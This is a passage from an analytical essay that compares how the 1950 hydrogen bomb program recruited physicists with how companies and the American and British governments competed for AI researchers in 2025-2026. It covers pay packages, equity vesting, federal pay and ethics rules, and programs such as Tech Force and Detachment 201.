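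Pay does not appear among these reasons. No private company was bidding for bomb designers, and the competing offer was usually a university post with students and the freedom to publish. Bethe, in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, recalls that the older physicists also felt a heavy responsibility to teach, because the war had shown how few competent scientists the country had. Universities were reluctant to release their best people. The refusals of 1950 are therefore good evidence that a reopened university could keep a physicist from weapons work, but they provide very little evidence about what a company could have done by offering several times a government salary.

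### Who came

John Wheeler, a Princeton theorist, was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him to join. He "certainly didn't want to do it" and put off deciding. At breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined for one moment that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler went to Los Alamos in March.

Wheeler's student Kenneth Ford followed, partly to stay with his mentor. In an excerpt from his memoir in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, Ford writes that he trusted America with powerful weapons and thought the world would be safer if America got the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did. The Korean War broke out while he was driving to New Mexico, so it cannot have been his reason for going. Both men came because of the Soviet threat, so people could still be recruited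 against a clear enemy without total war. But far fewer well-known scientists joined than had joined the Manhattan Project.

Los Alamos filled most of its posts with people who were not well known. In March 1950 Bradbury and his deputy Darol Froman lengthened the working week from 40 hours to 48 and planned to hire about 400 people within a year. Most of the new staff had just finished their doctorates, and only about a tenth were theoretical physicists. Teller was dissatisfied because he thought a dozen good people could be worth as much as the rest of the 400. Bradbury agreed that he could use "a Bethe or two" but said "they don't come by the dozen".

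The two sides later disagreed about whether the number of theorists at Los Alamos had grown. Teller and Wheeler reported in the summer of 1950 that the laboratory had fewer theoretical physicists than before. Bethe, citing figures from Bradbury, wrote in 1954 that the theoretical division grew from 22 to 35 during the year. Both could be right, since many of the recruits were due that summer and may have arrived after Teller and Wheeler counted. Neither side was impartial. Teller wanted a second laboratory, and Bethe was responding, by his own admission "in some anger", to a book that attacked Los Alamos. But Bradbury's figures cover the whole year, and as the laboratory's director he knew who worked there.

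Growth of more than half in a year is respectable for a program that leading physicists had denounced. Bethe credits the graduate schools. Before the war, the largest physics departments had about 50 graduate students each. Afterwards, with the government paying for veterans' education, they had 100, and some had more than 200. A laboratory that was unpopular with most of these people could still find enough who were willing to work there. The larger pool did not make it easier to recruit famous theorists, because their number had hardly changed.

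Los Alamos also already had a staff that wanted to build the bomb. When Bethe visited around April 1, 1950, and defended the advisory committee's position, he met "almost universal hostility". Teller recalled that opposition to the hydrogen bomb made no sense to the average worker at Los Alamos. The two men agreed on little else about this period, so their agreement here is strong evidence. But these employees were not typical physicists, because many had stayed in 1946, when most of their colleagues left, or had chosen weapons work later. A government starting a new laboratory in 1950 could have recruited only from the reluctant outsiders.

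### The Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in late June 1950, Truman committed ground troops within days, and China entered the war that autumn. Bethe and other holdouts now reluctantly agreed to advise the hydrogen bomb program. Bethe's decision was consistent with what he had told Bradbury in February, that a war might change his mind, although Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, calls his position on the weapon one of his most enigmatic.

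Bethe had other reasons besides the war. Early that summer the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had calculated that the existing design would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only at great expense. Further work by Ulam and Fermi suggested that even with enough tritium, the main fuel would not keep burning. Bradbury and others were urging Bethe to visit, and he came hoping to prove that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb, which would have made both countries safer. Teller wanted the opposite result, but the laboratory had regained one of its best theorists.

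Korea had less effect on others. In March 1951 Wheeler wrote to Feynman, his former student, that he put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more, meaning a much larger war than the one in Korea. He asked Feynman to work on the bomb until at least September 1952. Feynman, who was planning to spend the year in Brazil, declined. That December, after almost eighteen months of fighting in Korea, Teller told the advisory committee that physicists still had little interest in hydrogen weapons, partly because the country was not in a "hot war". The fighting was far from American professors and had not emptied their lecture halls.

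The draft put little pressure on senior physicists to join either. Congress had restored it in 1948, but the armed forces called up almost nobody between early 1949 and the invasion of South Korea. Even afterwards, men like Feynman and Schwinger, both in their early thirties, were too old. In 1943 men could be drafted up to the age of 37, so many of the senior physicists at Los Alamos, including Bethe at 36, were still of draft age. The loss of that pressure may explain a little of the difficulty in recruiting in 1950, but probably not much, because in 1943 such men could also have sought deferments for radar or other war research.

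The Korean War can't explain much of the laboratory's growth that year either. The war began in June, but Bradbury and Froman had planned the new posts in March, and in May Froman already expected the summer's arrivals to solve the staff shortage. The war's clearest effects were to bring in a few important consultants and to quiet the open opposition.

### Wheeler's group at Princeton

By the end of 1950 Wheeler had concluded that theorists would not move to New Mexico. "I have decided to take the work to the men", he told a colleague the following spring. Princeton set up Project Matterhorn B (the B stood for bomb) under an AEC contract to calculate whether particular designs would work. The project moved into its own building in May 1951, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer took part. Wheeler had assured his department that the work suited Princeton's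 strengths and would be good training for graduate students.

The wartime research agency OSRD had used the same method in 1941, when it let physicists change topic without leaving their universities. It worked less well in 1951. Galison and Bernstein conclude that it did not solve the recruiting problem, and Feynman's refusal supports them. Wheeler had offered him a place at Princeton, but distance from home was not his main objection. The plan also hurt Los Alamos, which lost Wheeler after little more than a year. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, saw his departure as abandonment, and Bradbury feared that it would weaken the laboratory further. Still, the Princeton theorists worked closely with Los Alamos on the first full test, and they would have done less if Wheeler had insisted that they move.

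### The Teller-Ulam idea

Some physicists may have stayed away because the project looked unlikely to succeed. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said that in January 1950 there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed". The AEC's official historians, Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, wrote that by autumn 1950 Teller "could offer little more than determination" (quoted in Galison and Bernstein).

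Teller and Ulam rescued the program in early 1951. Earlier designs relied on an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel to ignition, but the fuel lost heat too quickly. In a secret report of March 9, the two men proposed using the atomic bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density. Teller recognized that the bomb's radiation, which escapes ahead of the blast, could compress the fuel, and within a month he had a design on paper.

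Opinion changed almost at once. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet" and said that when physicists see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He also said his committee would never have opposed the program in 1949 if this idea had been proposed then. Nobody had answered the moral objections of 1949, but the committee discussed them little once the bomb looked feasible.

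Bethe joined in earnest after the technical breakthrough. His stated reason was the Soviet threat, not the elegance of the idea. He had hoped that the bomb was impossible, but if Americans could build one, so could the Soviet Union. Bethe wrote in 1954 that "once one is engaged in a race", one must try to win it, although he still considered the weapon a calamity. The breakthrough mattered to him mainly because it made the enemy more threatening, so his technical motive is hard to separate from his fear of the Soviet Union.

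The idea seems to have redirected existing staff more than it attracted new people. By Bethe's account the theoretical division doubled between 1949 and 1951, which would mean it grew from 22 people to about 44. It had already reached 35 by the end of 1950, so more than half of the increase came before anyone had the idea. Teller was still complaining about physicists' lack of interest nine months after the March report. But by early 1952 nearly everyone in the division was working on the hydrogen bomb, and they could now solve the problem without the dozen famous recruits whom Teller had failed to find.

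### The second laboratory

Teller believed a new institution would attract the people who had refused Los Alamos. He told the advisory committee in December 1951 that Los Alamos had become rigid and that competent scientists would come to a more flexible laboratory. The AEC opened a new laboratory at Livermore, California, in July 1952.

By then Los Alamos had finished the theoretical design of its first full hydrogen device, known as Mike. Bethe argues that Livermore came too late to speed up work on the first hydrogen bomb. He disliked Teller's campaign for the laboratory, but the dates support him. Livermore later became a major weapons laboratory, so Teller may have been right that it could recruit.

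Los Alamos tested Mike in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, exactly on schedule. Feynman never joined the project. Teller had left the laboratory more than a year before the test, after disputing who should run the work and complaining that the test date was too late.

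## Pay and private employers in the 2025 contest for AI researchers

No company was bidding for the physicists who turned down the hydrogen bomb in 1950. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit AI researchers with very large offers. Its latest models had disappointed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. He drew up a list of the researchers he most wanted for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began calling them.

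### Meta's offers

One call went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found the startup Vercept. *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* reports that when the first offer did not persuade him, Zuckerberg doubled it to $250 million, with up to $100 million in the first year, and that Deitke accepted after asking his peers for advice.

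Deitke confirmed the move, but the $250 million figure comes from press reports. The closest thing to confirmation of the pay came from Vercept's chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, who wrote that the "comp rumors are true", according to GeekWire. She was referring to Meta's superintelligence team in general and gave no figure for Deitke. Press reports at the time put the team's top packages at up to $300 million over four years. Meta probably did pay some people enormous sums, but the specific figures are less certain.

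Meta certainly hired others, though their pay is not always certain. Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, joined for a package that Fortune (2025) put at about $200 million, and Apple declined to make a counteroffer. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, also joined Meta. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a year-end review by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Zuckerberg visiting candidates at home, sometimes with homemade soup. Meta also compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers.

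Some of the best-known pay figures are the least reliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was trying to keep those employees, and Meta denied reports of massive packages, according to *AI Developers for $100 Million?* in Barron's. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He refused, but joined Meta a few months later on terms that may have been quite different.

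Tulloch did not stay at Meta long. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new family of models, and that his reasons for leaving were unclear. Elon Musk's company xAI also hired more than a dozen of Meta's less famous researchers and engineers. But Meta was still attracting people. Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI early in 2026, had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

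Packages of this size went to few people. Barron's cites a report that Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg put in charge of the effort, would start with 12 other new hires. Meta's ordinary research jobs paid between $305,000 and $581,000, according to Fortune. But a state program that wanted particular researchers would be bidding for some of the few who can expect $250 million.

### How equity ties researchers to a company

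Frontier labs pay their staff largely in equity, either shares or options to buy them. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it, so it is valuable only if the company's value rises. Employees earn each grant gradually through vesting, typically over about four years. Someone who resigns generally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic holds options to buy 100,000 shares at $2.91 each, the average exercise price of the options its staff held before the company listed on November 19, 2026. At the offering price of $83 a share, the options are worth about $8 million. If a quarter of them have not vested, the researcher would forfeit about $2 million by resigning.

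A rival company can make up that loss with cash or its own shares, as Meta did. A government salary replaces neither the lost shares nor the chance that they will keep rising in value. For people who joined Anthropic early, that rise has been worth far more than any salary, and someone deciding whether to leave a younger company today may hope for a similar gain.

Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so the labs have arranged occasional sales for their staff. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Only employees who had held their shares for two years could sell, which excluded recent recruits. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at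 OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

In another sale in August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. It has not yet listed, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, puts its expected listing in 2027. An OpenAI researcher with unvested shares who resigned in December 2026 would give them up shortly before they became easy to sell.

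Founders usually resist letting employees sell large amounts of stock before the company goes public because they fear that rich employees will stop working hard. 36氪 explains OpenAI's employee stock sales partly as a defense against Meta, which offered so much cash up front that the promise of future wealth was no longer enough. This is plausible, but without figures on who left afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the sales kept people or just made it easier for them to leave.

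Anthropic's listing provides much firmer numbers than the reports about Meta because the company had to disclose its employees' holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that, at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Individual holdings varied widely. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a model-based estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. CNBC counted at least 400 employees with more than $100 million.

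Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $81.91 five days after the listing. That disappointed anyone who paid $111.50 for the first shares traded, but it made little difference to employees whose options cost $2.91.

The prospect of a listing probably made some people hold on to their shares. When Anthropic let staff sell shares earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, suggests that some expected a better price after the listing. But people can usually keep vested shares after they resign, so those waiting to sell did not necessarily have to stay in their jobs.

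Employees are freer to leave once their company has gone public. Anthropic's non-founding employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that many would leave. Two weeks later, it was too early to know whether they would. The listing may be the most encouraging development in the job market for a state AGI program, because hundreds of experienced people no longer need a high salary. But they can also afford to retire, start companies or stay where they are, and many still have unvested shares.

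### Federal pay and the size of the gap

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which tops out just under $200,000 a year. A second limit caps most employees' combined salary, bonuses and allowances at about $250,000, the official salary of a cabinet secretary. Even NASA astronauts make between $104,898 and $161,141, according to Creative Collaboration's *At $250 million, top AI salaries dwarf those of the Manhattan Project* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article. Special hiring programs can exceed some of these limits, but none can offer shares.

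Adjusted for inflation, the ordinary federal pay ceiling is close to Oppenheimer's wartime salary. The main change is what a company would pay the same person. Private AI pay had passed the federal ceiling long before Meta's hiring spree. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staffing costs were around $345,000 per employee in 2014.

A simple calculation gives the cost of closing the gap:

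yearly gap = number of researchers × (private package per year − public salary)

Aschenbrenner expected a core team of a few hundred. Deitke's reported package comes to $62.5 million a year, which is $62.3 million more than an assumed public salary of $200,000. For a team of 300, that gap would total about $18.7 billion a year.

For comparison, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates what such a project might spend, based on the share of American economic output that earlier projects took. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent at its peak, a share equivalent to about $122 billion a year in mid-2025. NASA's spending during the Apollo moon program peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

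| Private package | Per person per year | Gap per person | Gap for 300 people | Share of $122 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deitke's reported offer | $62.5 million | $62.3 million | $18.7 billion | 15% |
| Average Anthropic holding, spread over four years | $11 million | $10.8 million | $3.2 billion | 2.7% |
| Top of Meta's ordinary range | $581,000 | $381,000 | $114 million | 0.1% |

The first row is close to a worst case, since no company is known to pay 300 researchers this much. The second probably overstates the cost of replacing Anthropic stock, because much of it has already vested and a new employer would not have to replace it. But it probably understates the cost of the people a program most wanted, who might be early employees with more than twice the average holding. The third row is realistic for competent researchers, though perhaps not for the few whom the frontier labs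 would fight to keep.

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power the money could buy and did not calculate a payroll. In their Apollo-sized case, they set aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware. A fifth of the smaller budget would be about $24 billion a year, which would cover even the most expensive of these teams and leave some money for other non-hardware costs.

The companies would probably raise their pay in response, so the real cost could be higher. After Meta began hiring, OpenAI offered more stock than its competitors, let new employees' options vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Companies could not respond so freely in the 1940s, when wage controls limited them too.

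### The rules on pay, ownership and fairness

A government that could find $122 billion a year for AGI could afford to pay its researchers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* similarly argues that high pay is rational for a company about to spend tens of billions on data centers. But Zuckerberg could double an offer when a recruit hesitated, while a federal manager cannot exceed the pay ceiling without legal authority. For a state program that hires its own staff, pay rules are therefore a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

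Congress could raise the pay ceiling. It could also copy some of the effect of vesting by promising a large cash bonus to anyone who stayed for four years, though recruits would have to trust a later Congress to pay it. The rest of what equity offers would be harder to copy, because a government program has no share price that might rise thirtyfold. Anthropic's staff also have a small say in how the company runs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of stock that has no economic value but gives employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters.

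Owning shares in an AI company causes a separate problem for recruits who are already rich. Federal criminal law generally bars executive-branch employees from official work that would affect their own financial interests. A state AGI program would make decisions that greatly affected Anthropic and OpenAI, such as which company won a contract. A researcher with $44 million in Anthropic shares would usually have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of those decisions. The tax code can postpone capital gains tax on a sale made for this reason, but in December 2026 most of Anthropic's employees could not yet sell most of their stock, so even a researcher willing to accept a lower salary might have to wait.

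The expectation of fair pay would be the hardest thing to change by statute. At Deitke's rate, a researcher would earn 250 times as much as the cabinet secretary responsible for the program. Colleagues would notice even much smaller differences. Young physicists at Los Alamos resented technicians who earned slightly more than they did, and 36氪 reports that newer OpenAI researchers were disappointed as they watched their colleagues cash out. A company can tolerate such resentment if the results are good, but an agency would also have to defend the payments to legislators and the public.

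### Whether money decides

Researchers sometimes turn down extraordinary sums. Tulloch first rejected Meta's offer and stayed at the company he had helped found, and Deitke rejected $125 million. Both later joined Meta, and in Deitke's case the only known change was that Meta had doubled its offer. Their refusals are weak evidence that a government could recruit such researchers for a few hundred thousand dollars, because they show only that money did not persuade them immediately.

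Deitke gave other reasons for his choice, telling GeekWire that Meta was "hiring an absolutely incredible team" and had the funding, resources and users to make transformative progress. These reasons are believable because frontier work requires good colleagues and a great deal of computing power, though people seldom say publicly that they moved for the money. Some of Meta's offers seem to have included access to thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, according to Storyboard18 (2025). A former head of North American recruiting at DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a famous hire can draw in other talent, but she warned against collecting "a trophy case of researchers".

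The physicists at Los Alamos valued the same things, and a state program could try to offer them, though it might have trouble with computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 reached $650 billion. A program with the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would have less than a fifth of that 2026 figure. Berg and Ho avoid this difficulty by assuming that the government would combine the private sector's computing resources. The state program would then have the largest collection of chips, which would give researchers a strong reason to join.

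A sense of mission might also make up for some lost pay. Fore writes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. But generous people are not necessarily easier to recruit. If an employee planned to donate unvested shares worth $10 million, resigning would deprive charities of that money. And someone who joined Anthropic out of concern about AI may believe that staying there is the best way to act on it.

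Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, an essay in Nature, that public institutions should not try to match industry pay. They believe the huge packages are based on the myth of the "10x engineer", one person who can do the work of ten. They cite studies in which papers by larger teams had more impact and the most cited scientists did their best-known work with many co-authors. They want universities to spread salaries more evenly, raise the pay of students and junior researchers, and compete for researchers by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose.

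The hydrogen bomb program partly supports Sanders and Schneier's argument because it hired mostly recent PhDs, but it stalled until Teller and Ulam found a workable design. Studies of team size do not show how much a few exceptional members matter, because a large team can depend heavily on them. Sanders and Schneier's main example of public AI is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities built for trustworthy use in business and government, not to compete with the frontier labs. It shows that public institutions can build a useful model without matching Meta's pay, but not that they can build AGI that way.

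Sanders and Schneier also cite a large study in which young, highly cited AI researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Universities lose these young researchers most easily, even though they already offer freedom and public purpose.

According to the essay, companies that let their researchers publish can hire them at salaries about 20 percent lower than companies that forbid it. Even if that held for the top packages, which is doubtful, Deitke's $62.5 million a year would only fall to $50 million. A secret state program would not get the discount, because it could not let most of its researchers publish.

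## Government hiring of AI specialists in the United States and Britain since 2023

While Meta was offering nine-figure packages to a few researchers, including Matt Deitke, the American and British governments were hiring AI specialists on public salaries. The governments wanted people to test models, advise generals and install AI tools in government offices, not to build AGI, and most of their recruits were much less sought after than those researchers. But a state AGI program would have to recruit in the same job market, so the governments' hiring results are the closest thing to a test of how well it could recruit.

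### The American hiring drive and the losses of 2025

In an executive order of October 30, 2023, President Biden told federal agencies to hire AI specialists quickly, without setting an overall number. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire directly into several kinds of AI job and encouraged them to use bonuses and special salary rates that the law already allowed. Federal pay ceilings did not change. Recruits took permanent posts or fellowships of a year or two, and the ordinary conflict-of-interest laws applied to all of them.

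The White House counted more than 150 hires by April 2024 and more than 200 by July, but these were "AI and AI-enabling" staff, a category that included data scientists and managers of technology projects. The Department of Homeland Security wanted an "AI Corps" of 50 and announced its first ten members in June. This hiring was quick by federal standards, and agencies could evidently find competent specialists who would work for government pay. But they were mostly not looking for frontier researchers, so the drive is poor evidence about whether they could have hired any.

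Many of these recruits would still have been on probation when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and staff on probation are the easiest federal workers to dismiss. Agencies dismissed thousands of probationary employees that February. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software team. It is unclear how many of Biden's 200 recruits lost their jobs.

Losses across the government were much larger. The administration pushed out more than 20,000 technologists in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* cites official figures showing that the Pentagon alone lost 24,366 technical employees by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, so the two counts must define technical work differently. OPM's definition is broad,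 and only about 7,600 of the people the Pentagon lost worked in information technology. Most of the 377,722 people who left the federal government between December 2024 and January 2026 left voluntarily, though the administration had been encouraging them to go.

Job security had been one of the few things a federal agency could offer that a startup could not. A specialist who joined in 2024 partly for that reason might well have regretted the choice by the following spring, and anyone considering a later offer knew what had happened. The administration was soon recruiting again. Newhouse (2026) reported in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that OPM was relying on job sites for students, postings shared by several agencies and special programs for technologists, all of which the Biden administration had also used.

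### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024. Two of the four came from the senior ranks of a frontier lab, more than in any other American program described here.

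Col. Dave Butler, an Army spokesman, said that the country had often brought in top talent this way during wars and was now doing it "ahead of wartime". The Army could do without the first of the five wartime conditions, as this implies, but only by asking recruits for very little. Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) describes a four-week course followed by one weekend a month. A new lieutenant colonel earns a little under $1,000 for a weekend of reserve duty, so pay can hardly have been a reason to join or to refuse.

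In 1943 Robert Bacher was ready to resign from Los Alamos if the Army put the laboratory's scientists in uniform. The technology executives who joined the Army Reserve in 2025 wore the uniform willingly, probably because they did not have to leave industry to serve and could keep their jobs, salaries and shares.

A few weeks after the Army commissioned its first cohort of tech executives, an official asked about their projects told Defense One that "there isn't an answer yet". By June 2026 they had advised on munitions supply chain data, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategy for autonomous systems and drone defense, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). That month the Army commissioned three more officers, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. The Army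 also reported that its direct commissioning program now takes about six months to bring in an officer, down from more than 18.

Seven officers serving two days a month contribute a total of 168 days a year, about two-thirds of one full-time job. Nobody could develop a frontier model on that schedule, though the officers may serve more than the minimum, and even a few hours of good advice to a general can be very useful.

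The ethics rules narrowed what the officers could do even in those hours. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four would not step back from business dealings with the Pentagon. A year later, an Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting the officers' financial interests and that Army lawyers reviewed each task (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Both accounts could be right if the first concerned the executives' company jobs and the second their Army work. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, The Next Web reported.

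If the Army enforces the stricter rule, it loses much of what it recruited these people for. DefenseScoop quotes a description of one officer who "cannot deal with any program AI" in his reserve role but has been very helpful on managing the Army's own talent. A state AGI program would want him for AI work, which he is not allowed to do in that role.

### US Tech Force

OPM launched the much larger US Tech Force in December 2025. Earlier that year, the administration had dismantled many of the government's technology units, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds* (2025). The program aimed to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in agencies for two years each. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, gave a pay range of about $130,000 to $195,000 and a deadline of the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent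 for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The program's website listed a range of $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025).

More than two dozen companies, among them Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and xAI, agreed to train and mentor the recruits and to consider hiring them afterwards. The prospect of moving into the industry after two years of public work makes the program attractive to a 25-year-old, even if the salary alone might not. It adds little for someone who already has a job at a frontier lab.

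OPM missed its deadline by a wide margin. It did not begin offering candidates to agencies until about April. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, of whom ten had started work, and in June about 60 were working. In mid-November Kupor said the program was "going really well" and had about 500 engineers, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An OPM spokesperson said the program would still reach 1,000.

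The May figures are the most informative because they count acceptances and starts separately. If 200 people had accepted jobs and only ten had begun, the program's main trouble that spring was getting recruits started, not finding them. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's program for approving cloud software, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave afterward. A well-run state AGI program could fix much of this, and would have to, because a researcher who waits months for a start date will hear from other employers.

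Tech Force also invited experienced engineering managers to take leave from their companies, work full time for the government and then return, as professors on leave had done in the 1940s. OPM hoped for more than 100 of them, and OpenAI was among the companies expected to send some. Unlike the professors, however, these managers could lose unvested stock. *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) calls this an "existential challenge" for the program, since nearly anyone OPM wanted to recruit from the private sector would have a substantial amount of such stock.

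The obstacle was a criminal statute that bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. If a company's shares vested during their owner's government service, a prosecutor might treat them as such pay. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed this in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). It considered a hypothetical employee of a large, listed technology company who took a year's unpaid leave to join an agency. The employee had received stock in December 2024, before any talk of government service, and the shares vested quarterly over three years as long as the person remained employed.

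The lawyers concluded that the shares could generally keep vesting. The statute prohibits a payment only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government service, and the company had awarded the stock for earlier reasons and would have let it vest during other kinds of leave. They expected the same reasoning to apply to options that vest only with time.

This removes much of the cost of joining. The Anthropic researcher in the earlier example would forfeit about $2 million in unvested options by resigning, but might keep them by going on leave. The researcher would still take a large pay cut and would probably miss new stock grants, but the total loss would be far smaller. This may help recruiting more than any salary increase the government could realistically offer, at no cost to taxpayers.

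The opinion would be hard to use for a state AGI program, though, because it depends on facts that such a program would change. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their company, and described the recruits as mid-level staff working on separate technical projects, with no say over policy. The lawyers also warned of a problem if a federal contract provided a large part of the company's revenue. An engineer on leave from OpenAI can repair a benefits system without affecting OpenAI's share price, but could hardly avoid affecting it when choosing a training method for a government AGI. If OpenAI were the program's main contractor, the government might also be its largest customer.

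The lawyers also left out start-ups and the elaborate pay packages of senior executives. It is unclear whether OpenAI, which is unlisted but has more than a billion users, counts as a start-up for this purpose.

Two lawyers disliked the arrangement even for ordinary government technology work. Richard Painter, who advised George W. Bush's White House on ethics, told Nextgov/FCW that giving official advice on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that White House. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. OPM can answer that recusal resolves these conflicts, and it probably does for a software engineer at a small agency.

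The company also has to agree to the leave. Microsoft can spare a good engineering manager for a year or two and may benefit from the connection. A frontier lab has little reason to lend its best researcher to a government competitor and could refuse.

### War Force

In the summer of 2026 OPM and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started a branch of Tech Force named War Force. Defense News reported that it sought hundreds of software engineers. But in *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, OPM promised only a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants", a goal the program could meet while hiring very few. Applicants had to be citizens who could obtain a security clearance.

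Pay started at $125,776, which was at the low end even for Tech Force, and appointments could last no more than two years. Recruits joined as federal employees, so the usual conflict-of-interest laws applied. The Pentagon was recruiting after its civilian workforce had fallen by almost 11 percent, from 778,188 to 695,248, in little more than a year. It planned to interview candidates in late July and August, but it is unclear how many it hired.

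The engineers were to join military units and get AI and other software working there. This is useful work, but it requires patience with old computer systems more than the ability to train a frontier model. Later postings had even less to do with AGI. OPM's *Mission Engineer* posting, open until December 22, 2026, offers $143,913 to $187,093. The job involves simulating missiles, radars and aircraft, and lasts two years with a possible extension to four.

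A two-year term suits someone who wants to serve and then leave, and it probably makes recruiting easier, but it would be awkward for a project that takes longer. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested the first bomb in July 1945, so a physicist who joined at the start on a strict two-year term would have left about three months before the test. On a longer project, War Force would need to persuade each of its engineers to renew when their experience made them most valuable to other employers.

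### NSPM-11 and the AI reserve

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), whose full text is in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It mainly aims to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster. Agencies may develop AI themselves where a commercial product is unsuitable, but the staffing section is titled "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", which suggests that the new staff would mainly help agencies adopt AI rather than develop it.

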